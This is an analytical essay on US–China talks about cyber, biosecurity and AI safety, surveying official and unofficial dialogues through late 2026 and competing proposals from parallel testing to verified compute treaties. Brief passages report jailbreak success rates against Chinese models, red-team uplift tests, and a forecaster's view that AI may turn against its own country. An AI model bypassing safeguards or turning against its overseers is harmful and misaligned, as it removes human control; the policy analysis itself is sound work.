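# What US–China cyber and biosecurity talks can teach AI safety talks

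## The cyber, biosecurity and AI talks so far

The United States and China held their first official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in May 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a regular dialogue. They had already held official and unofficial talks for well over a decade on two other technologies that worry both countries. The cybersecurity talks covered intrusion into computer networks and the theft of data from them, and the biosecurity talks covered accidental or deliberate harm from pathogens. Anyone using these earlier talks to judge what to expect from the AI talks needs to know who met, when, and what they agreed.

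### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify these talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials, who can commit their governments. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts, and the officials usually speak in a personal capacity. Track II talks include only outside experts, many of them former officials or retired military officers. The distinction between Track 1.5 and Track II is less clear on the Chinese side, where most universities and think tanks belong to the state.

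In *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026), former US officials Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman explain the purpose of unofficial talks. They have spent seven years in a Track II (unofficial) dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Edelman says officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of each new problem, but outside experts do, and they can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap. Because the experts cannot commit their governments to anything, either government can disown the result or adopt the parts it likes. The hope is that a Track II dialogue supplies better ideas than official talks, though Edelman does not think it can claim better access.

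It is hard to show whether it does. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, Edelman's Chinese counterpart in the dialogue, called in May 2026 for a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Four months later the two governments agreed to create one. That fits the theory, but hotlines are common in arms control and officials could have thought of one on their own. Hass and Edelman are also judging their own work, though Hass at least does not oversell it. He calls progress "very jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and others that move things forward suddenly.

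### Cyber talks

The unofficial cyber talks came first. In 2009 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, began meeting with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank that Western analysts link to the Ministry of State Security. Officials from both governments sat in, which made the meetings a Track 1.5 dialogue.

Official talks followed four years later. In April 2013 Secretary of State John Kerry announced a joint working group on cyber issues. In June President Obama raised hacking, specifically the theft of intellectual property, with Xi Jinping at their summit at Sunnylands in California. The working group first met in Washington in July. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and China suspended the group.

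The next agreement came in September 2015, when Obama and Xi pledged during Xi's state visit that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which met three times between December 2015 and December 2016. The first Trump administration replaced it with a Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which met once, in October 2017, and then lapsed.

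### Biosecurity talks

In biosecurity, by contrast, a treaty has existed throughout, and most bilateral work has been unofficial. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The United States joined that year and China in 1984. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no standing inspection system. Member states spent years negotiating one, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The two governments have therefore met on biological weapons mainly at the treaty's conferences in Geneva, as two of its many members.

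Scientists filled some of the gap. From the mid-2010s the two countries' national science academies held joint workshops on emerging infections and laboratory safety, including one in Harbin in January 2019. In 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles that institutions can use to write codes of conduct for scientists. China has since urged BWC members to endorse them, so this unofficial work reached official diplomacy, at least on China's side.

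More recently, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that also works on biological risks, has held unofficial biosecurity talks with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), a Beijing body close to the Foreign Ministry. The talks have produced a joint statement.

### AI talks in 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Envoys met behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Neither government announced an agreement, but each published its own summary the next day, and SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites ‘Misuse’ of AI by China* quotes both. The American spokesperson said the two sides had discussed their approaches to AI safety and risk management, and that the United States had raised concerns over misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but named no case. China's Foreign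 Ministry reported a "stern stance" against American restrictions on its AI sector, chiefly the export controls on advanced chips, and asked for the United Nations to lead on global AI governance. It also said that both sides saw risks as well as opportunities in AI.

Hass calls the meeting "shambolic". He says the diplomats had not prepared it, and the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting should achieve. Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, had proposed at the time judging the meeting by whether the talks continued. The two governments held no second round under Biden and no further formal discussion of AI risks until 2026.

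They did reach one agreement in the meantime. At a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their written accounts, so it is better documented than much of what followed. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call it the most significant advance in a modest record.

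The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although Camp and Bachman paraphrase it as a promise not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. It leaves AI free to assist with early warning, intelligence analysis and strike planning, which all come before that decision. The leaders also provided no way to check compliance. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, has proposed building on the statement with more detailed rules, but he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

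It is also unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed to the nuclear statement. *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits them with producing it, but six months and a leaders' summit separated the two. The parts of each government's Geneva summary that SecurityWeek reports don't mention nuclear weapons.

### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on it. The announcement gave no scope, agenda or list of participants.

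The details came only from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who ranked coming talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal hackers, and expected them to begin within four to eight weeks. China confirmed neither the aim nor the timetable. The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), had a subtitle about workers, farmers and industry.

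Bessent's eight weeks ran out around 10 July. On 21 July, Reuters was still reporting the dialogue as a plan, according to Asia Times. The first official conversation on AI that the Chinese side reported took place on 20 September, days before Xi's return visit, at trade talks in New York between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua, covers AI in a single sentence at the end. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent pressed that weekend for an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to tell the other about a serious AI incident.

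### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September produced the fullest written record so far. Each government again published its own document, but this time the two nearly match. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh and records an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, a next exchange in November 2026, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contains the same three items in almost the same words, with the next exchange due "by" November rather than in November. Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange, so they presumably count the New York conversation as the first.

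The two documents use different names for the technology. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and stated that both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout and did not mention such an agreement. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, but researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost everything. An American official who speaks of an SI incident may therefore mean trouble with an ordinary chatbot or coding program. A reader who understands the term in its older sense will think the two governments have agreed to discuss something much more advanced than they have.

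Neither government published rules for the channel. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese ministry said that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthrough. The article also quotes Wang Zichen, a Beijing think-tank official, who saw the working-level arrangements as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

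Some weeks later, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent described the dialogue as established but said the two countries were still setting up the channel. Sputnik reported the speech on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its account agrees with the September documents.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, the same kind of measure Beijing had protested in Geneva.

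The written and spoken accounts of this meeting differ more than those of any other. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes the remarks on AI to Xi alone. He said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The only agreement Xinhua records between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It mentions neither the incident channel nor the exchange due that month. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), Trump warned during the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

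Bessent gave a different account the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. Xinhua's readout doesn't mention military AI. China may still accept the principle, since governments choose what goes into a readout and Xi's words about human control are broad enough to cover it. But the report that the two presidents agreed on it is based on Bessent's spoken remarks.

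The content of the understanding is uncertain too. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent describing it in more than one way. He first said that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" would start without a human being involved. A drone that picks its own target in the middle of a battle would break the first rule but could satisfy the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 nuclear statement covers far less, but both governments put it in writing.

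Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### AI beside the two older fields

Cyber and biological risks are likely to be subjects of the AI talks, as well as precedents for them. Hass expects the most pressing issue to be AI's power to amplify cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Edelman reports that Chinese participants have raised the danger of AI helping terrorists make biological weapons. How useful the earlier talks are as a guide to the new ones depends on how similar the fields are. The table sets out common comparisons.

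| Feature | Cyber and biology | AI | Supposed to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use (civilian and military, or helpful and harmful) | The same skills serve defence and attack, or vaccines and weapons | The same model serves business, science and attackers | Alike |
| Who holds the technology | Largely companies, universities and laboratories | Largely companies | Alike |
| Attribution (establishing who or what caused an incident) | Hard to trace an intrusion or an outbreak to its source | Hard to tell an attack from a malfunction, or to trace either | Alike |
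| Physical inputs | Code and microbes are easy to copy and hide | The most capable models need large numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors could count | Different |
| Shared danger | Each side mainly fears what the other, or a third party, will do | Both sides may also fear losing control of their own systems | Different |
| Verification (checking that a party keeps its word) | No standing inspections under the BWC or the 2015 cyber agreement | Chips and data centres may give inspectors something to check | Different |

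## Three views of what AI talks can achieve

Analysts who accept most of these comparisons still disagree about what the AI talks can achieve. Those outside China, mostly in the United States, have taken three positions. Some expect the two governments to exchange technical knowledge and make their AI safer for their own reasons, without striking a bargain. Others would talk to Beijing but sign nothing. A smaller group believes the two countries could agree to real limits on AI and check that each side keeps them. Nearly all of these analysts wrote before the September summit, so they didn't know the governments would agree on an incident channel.

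### Technical exchange and parallel measures

Sheehan (2026) proposes the most modest approach, "AI safety in parallel," in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He recommends that each country instead test its AI and limit the dangers for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Each country then makes the most important decisions itself, but talks can help both get better at building AI safely and give each government some idea of what the other is doing. Without that information, Sheehan expects leaders in both capitals to assume that the other side has abandoned caution in order to win.

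Sheehan doesn't think this requires trust. Suppose Chinese officials claim to be worried about AI-designed pathogens and to test their models for the danger. The claim alone proves little, but a detailed conversation will usually show the Americans whether their counterparts have really studied the problem. Sheehan calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, as opposed to its intentions. He concedes that a government can understand a risk and still do nothing about it. Even so, this is better evidence than a promise, because it is harder for a delegation to make up a testing programme on the spot than to give a pledge it doesn't mean.

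Sheehan also rejects any deal in which China would promise more caution and the United States would relax its export controls on chips. His colleague Scott Singer agrees, and adds in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that a grand bargain to ease AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. Sheehan reasons that the safety problem keeps changing and nobody yet knows how to solve it, so a government that works on it only as a favour to another will do it badly. This is persuasive for research and testing, but less so for steps simple enough to count, such as scrapping missiles, because a government can complete those even if it is reluctant.

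In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and Carl Schonander, a former US diplomat, set out the most detailed agenda for such talks. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly and compare methods, starting with cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and reliability failures, such as defective code that damages critical infrastructure. The experts would mostly discuss how to test models before release, including by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

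They would leave chips and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. They would also avoid pressing China to restrict its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's involvement. Nearly all Chinese models are open-weight, and Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this proposal as more than the next phase of talks can deliver. The September agreement fell between their more modest position and Triolo's, with an incident channel but no published red lines.

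They offer the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model. On their reading, Biden and Xi had each already decided to keep humans in control of nuclear use, whatever the other did, and negotiated only when and where to announce it. This would explain how the two governments could agree without any way to check compliance. It also suggests that the statement changed little, since both would have behaved the same way without it.

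A harder problem is how to share safety methods without helping a rival build stronger AI. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) propose that the two countries discuss how to run tests but not what the tests find. In one example, people with different levels of expertise try to make a dangerous substance, or a harmless stand-in for it, in a laboratory. Researchers measure whether participants work faster or more accurately with an AI model than with published literature alone. The two countries could compare laboratory security and the choice of stand-ins, while each kept secret how its experts got the model to help. They could also discuss filters that block harmful output, but nothing that requires access to a model's inner workings.

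Even with those precautions, a test for a dangerous capability can reveal how to build it. Sheehan acknowledges this and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable is probably worth giving even to an adversary. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to argue over each technique separately.

Americans have a selfish reason to take some of that risk, because criminals anywhere could exploit weak safeguards in Chinese models to attack American targets. Knight and Singer cite US government tests in which a DeepSeek model from 2025 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Common techniques for bypassing safeguards produced harmful responses from Chinese models of this kind 94% of the time, compared with 8% for comparable American ones.

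#### What they take from the record

These writers cite a case from biology in which a country changed its rules without a treaty. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. Beijing first praised the work, then punished him after scientists around the world objected. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, international bodies then encouraged China to develop standards, and Beijing outlawed unauthorised editing of heritable genes, required central approval for research on human gene editing, and set up a national ethics committee. Many of China's rules now match those of Europe and North America, "at least on paper".

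This is close to what Sheehan has in mind, but it was an easy case. The scandal embarrassed Beijing at home too, so it is hard to say how much foreign encouragement mattered. China also gave up very little, because edited babies offer no military or economic advantage. Restraint in AI might require either country to give up a great deal.

The cyber record is mainly a warning. In the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat now at the Centre for the Governance of AI, called the 2015 cyber agreement short-lived and unenforceable. Whether a theft broke the agreement depended on the thief's intent, and neither government trusts the other to judge that. A promise about AI could fail in the same way if breaking it also depended on intent. Kimmel would start with exchanges of information that require little from either government, on one or two technical topics where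 their interests align, and build towards closer cooperation.

*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the Cold War as a more successful precedent. American and Soviet experts worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. But they did that work to support treaties with numerical limits, so the precedent supports the case for a treaty at least as well as the case for technical exchange without one.

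### Kimmel's poll

Kimmel also asked people with experience of such talks what they expected from talks on AI. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump and Biden. Another six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II talks about it. They rated each of twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks could lead to meaningful progress, and on value, meaning the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

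Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, where talks could build on the 2024 statement, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, which companies and governments in both countries use. The Track II and AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were AI help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

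Thirteen people are too few to show what former officials or AI safety experts in general believe, especially since Kimmel found them through professional contacts and referrals. The former officials were also all American, although progress on any topic depends on Beijing too. The rankings are fragile because, in a group of seven, one person changing an answer from 2 to 4 shifts the average by almost 0.3 points, which could move a borderline topic across the 50% line.

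A few generally hopeful respondents would be enough to produce the gap between the groups on nearly every topic, because the same few people rated all twelve. People who expect nothing from unofficial talks are also unlikely to spend years attending them. The poll is better evidence of why experienced negotiators are doubtful. The seven negotiators doubted that official talks with China could make progress on most of the topics, but they did not dismiss the risks or the value of cooperation.

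### Talk but sign nothing

A week before Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advised the US government to talk to China about AI but not to sign anything. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels, voluntary norms and efforts to build consensus on military AI, since none of them would constrain American development. It opposes signed limits because a country that keeps them can fall behind one that doesn't.

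A country can openly abandon an agreement after others have planned around it. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the tonnage of their battleships. For about a decade they built ships to fit the limits. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the treaty.

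Countries can also break an agreement in secret. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. South Africa and Iraq also turned out to have had programmes. R Street considers secret violations the worse failure, because the countries that complied had no warning.

R Street attributes both failures to weak verification and mild consequences for breaking the rules, but weak verification doesn't explain why the naval treaty failed. Battleships are hard to hide and Japan left the treaty openly, so better inspections would not have kept it from leaving. The other navies needed a way to respond quickly after it left.

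The BWC fits the complaint about verification much better, but the American loss is less clear than R Street suggests. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty opened for signature, partly because he saw little military use for them. The United States therefore didn't give up an arsenal it had planned to keep. Its renunciation looks more like a parallel measure that was later followed by a treaty.

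R Street expects AI to be harder to limit than ships or germs. An inspector can't infer much about what a model can do from its number of parameters, the values it learns in training, so AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage. Permitted research also looks the same as forbidden research. Treaty advocates would answer that inspectors should count chips instead of parameters.

R Street was also worried that the Treasury was leading the American side. Finance ministries are used to negotiating formal commitments, and summits create pressure to announce something. Bessent's announcement of an understanding on military AI after the Shenzhen meeting partly supports this concern. But nobody appears to have signed anything, so the understanding did not create the enforceable limit R Street feared.

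#### The charges against Beijing

R Street's argument would apply to any rival, but other sceptics object to China in particular. Their charges appear even in work by people who don't share their conclusion. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of expert comments, includes the charge that Beijing has a long history of deception in military communication and arms control. On this view, China will use AI talks as cover for complaints about export controls. China's summary of the Geneva meeting gives the critics some support, as do American accounts that the United States sent technical experts while China sent mainly diplomats.

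Kimmel sets out the related charge that Beijing stalls. Drawn-out negotiations help whichever side prefers the status quo. Kimmel adds that the Americans may also have reasons to talk without acting, such as wanting something friendly for a summit document. Stalling does the most damage if Washington postpones its own measures while talks continue. In November it did not wait, and tightened chip limits just before the Shenzhen meeting.

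Critics also say that the two governments use the same words to mean different things. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", which could mean AI that is safe for its users or Chinese technology that foreigners can't interfere with. The same ambiguity has caused problems in cyber talks. An agreement that uses such words may commit the two sides to different things. Washington is also unclear when it uses "super intelligence" for every kind of AI.

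Finally, critics charge that China has enforced its earlier cyber and trade commitments slowly and inadequately. Kimmel accepts that they have a point but still favours talks on dangers that threaten both countries. Export controls can stay in the economic talks, where officials already discuss them. Kimmel expects no agreement on censorship.

Even people who expect no results from talks may find them useful. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who says that talking shows Washington where China's AI is going and where it is succeeding or failing, and helps it understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. That is as good a reason for Chinese officials to reveal as little as possible as it is for Americans to attend, and such secrecy would undermine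 the frank technical exchange that Sheehan wants.

For now, R Street and Sheehan would support many of the same meetings. R Street even accepts voluntary norms, while MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks should not aim at shared norms. The clearer difference between R Street and Sheehan is that, if the talks go well, Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus, while R Street says negotiators must avoid one.

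### Limits that both sides could check

Advocates of limits agree that a promise nobody can check is weak. But they think AI offers something to check, because training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes large numbers of advanced chips. A handful of companies design these chips, and few factories can make them.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and drafts a new treaty. Under the treaty, governments would agree on a threshold for training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, and models above it would need close oversight. The proposals reviewed in the paper put this threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The new treaty leaves the number to AI safety institutes, which are government bodies in several countries that test advanced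 models.

Above the line, the institutes would test each model at intervals during its development. The treaty is conditional because development could continue unless an institute found an unacceptable risk, in which case the government would have to ensure that the developer paused. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use. Governments would also track chips through customs and financial records, look for data centres from a distance, and allow inspectors to visit.

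The proposal borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows challenge inspections when members suspect a violation. Its supporters can therefore read the record on biological weapons differently from R Street. The Soviet programme grew under a treaty without inspectors, which may be an argument for including them.

Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge several weak points. Nobody yet knows how to design safety tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and Britain's institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Governments would have to revise the compute threshold as developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The public might support a treaty only after AI had caused serious harm.

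The scheme also relies on trust in the institutes. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would need to accept its results. The United States would then depend on a Chinese institute's assessment of Chinese models. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

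#### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a far more ambitious proposal in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, in the older sense of the term, from 2030 to 2040. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, explains how the deal would work. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips by supervising a few companies and factories. They then trace existing chips by checking sales records and locating large data centres, which consume too much electricity to hide easily. The project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. Finally, the governments move the chips to licensed data centres that the other country's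 auditors can inspect. Each country could hide the remaining 1.5%, but the project calculates that a secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with so few.

Companies would keep training models in these data centres, but only up to a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the countries would pause with models roughly as capable as the best human experts, and use those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

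Plan A also addresses the problem of open exit. According to the blog post, arms control agreements often collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The plan is therefore designed to need the agreement for only a decade or two. Kokotajlo also wants data centres built under the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down, so that the two countries don't resume the race with far more chips than before. But a government that has just left the agreement would have little reason to let anyone destroy its data centres.

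Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

Kokotajlo also thinks AI might allow cooperation that other weapons have not. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident and destroy it, but he thinks its AI is more likely than not to turn on it under current conditions. If both governments came to believe that, each would have a reason to restrain its own programme as well as its rival's.

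#### Would China accept limits?

The Astral Codex Ten blog post reports the project's view that an enforced tie in AI would suit Beijing, because China is currently losing the race. Kimmel agrees that China is behind, but expects Beijing to see such a deal as a covert way to contain China's rise. He points to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from behind.

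Kimmel has the advantage of citing something China is actually doing, while Plan A depends on what China might do in a situation that has never arisen. But the nuclear comparison is inexact, because a freeze on nuclear arsenals today would leave China with far fewer warheads than the United States, whereas Plan A would hold the leader back until China caught up. Beijing might prefer that to a freeze, provided it believed Washington would wait.

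Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that checking compliance could sustain such a deal. Inspectors can report whether a country is complying, but they can't give it a reason to continue when its leaders or its relative power change. Both sides would also have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors themselves. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't yet exist. According to the blog post, the technology should be ready within one to two years.

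Some proposed limits are much milder. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American AI. He would keep export controls tight throughout. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written before the September dialogue, urges the two governments to explore managing how quickly the most advanced AI develops.

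Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That would begin much like Sheehan's parallel measures, but Kokotajlo hopes to reach a verified deal, while Sheehan thinks the talks are worth having without one.

### Six questions behind the disagreement

Much of the dispute depends on facts that evidence can help to establish:

1. **Did the 2015 cyber agreement change China's behaviour?** If theft fell even for a while, an unverified promise can be worth something. If it never fell, the case for signing nothing is stronger.
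2. **Can each side tell who caused an incident?** A government can't enforce a promise, or make much use of an incident channel, if it can't distinguish a state attack from a crime or a malfunction.
3. **Could anyone check compliance with an AI agreement?** R Street says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. The AI Futures Project thinks chips would serve.
4. **How far can the two governments speak for their companies and laboratories?** Technical exchange needs their expertise, and limits need their obedience.
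5. **Do both governments fear losing control of AI?** Kokotajlo's case for restraint depends on it. Critics suspect that when Chinese leaders speak of control, they often mean something else.
6. **Do channels stay open in a crisis?** Even R Street supports a crisis channel, but Kimmel recalls that China's military did not take the American defence secretary's call during the 2023 balloon incident.

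## How Chinese officials and scholars read the record

Most of the American writers ask what China's past conduct implies about its reliability. Chinese officials ask the same question about the United States, and they point first to American hacking. Chinese scholars share many of the officials' complaints, but they make more specific proposals for the AI talks and sometimes criticise Beijing.

### The cyber grievance

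In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant publicly traced years of hacking of companies to a Chinese military unit in Shanghai. Two days before Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands that June, newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden had copied while working as a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). Days after the meeting, Snowden told a Hong Kong newspaper that the NSA had broken into networks in Hong Kong and mainland China. When the official working group first met in July, the US government was demanding restraint after its own large-scale hacking had been exposed. Later leaks showed that the NSA had also entered the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

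American officials answered that all states spy for their own security, and that they objected only to stealing trade secrets to benefit companies. The 2015 cyber agreement followed that distinction, banning the theft Washington accused China of but not restricting the spying Snowden had revealed. The distinction favored the United States, whose companies had more secrets worth stealing, so Beijing understandably thought the talks were one-sided. After the 2014 indictments, China's Foreign Ministry replied that China was itself a victim of American cyber theft and surveillance.

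Snowden's documents confirm the claim that the United States hacked important Chinese targets. They don't refute the American complaint, because hacking Huawei to spy on it is different from giving its designs to a competitor.

Chinese officials now extend the grievance to AI. In March 2026 a Chinese television reporter asked about reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools to search China's power grids and utilities for weaknesses. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, replied that the United States had "long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace". The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) also records her accusation that, since before AI, the United States has been attacking Chinese infrastructure and planting access there for later use. In July, *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026),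 an article in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cited a *Financial Times* report that the NSA was using Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, in offensive cyber missions.

Mao named no network and offered no evidence. American officials make the same charge against China. In 2024 the head of US Cyber Command said that groups linked to China had sought ways to disrupt an American military intervention. Both charges may well be true, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies could check which country is the "leading" source of instability.

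Beijing has a similar complaint about biological weapons. Its diplomats have for years blamed Washington for the BWC's lack of an inspection system, and the United States did reject the draft in 2001. So when Americans describe China as the unreliable party, China can point to a documented American action in both fields.

### Equal standing

China's official statements on AI are short and mostly about principles. On 28 September 2026, two days after the summit documents appeared, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI. According to Wu and Feng's Xinhua report *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (2026), Guo linked this to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

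State media are blunter. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. On 30 August it said that before any "substantive" talks, the United States had to prove that its own AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account also called for a clear line around "genuine security threats". It warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). Xi had made a milder version of the point in July, when he opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

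This reflects a suspicion that Washington presents a geopolitical blockade as a safety measure. In East View Press' *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility*, Li Yan, of the state think tank China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, accuses some Americans of portraying Chinese AI as a security threat because an open attempt to block trade and technology would win little support. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, complain that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. But the order also covered America's allies, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, so it is weaker evidence for a blockade of China than it may appear.

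Bessent's public remarks in May support the charge better. He said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and spoke of putting American best practices and values into AI models and then rolling them out to the world. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a report by Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai, reads this as an attempt to write global rules from a position of strength, and the remarks are hard to read any other way.

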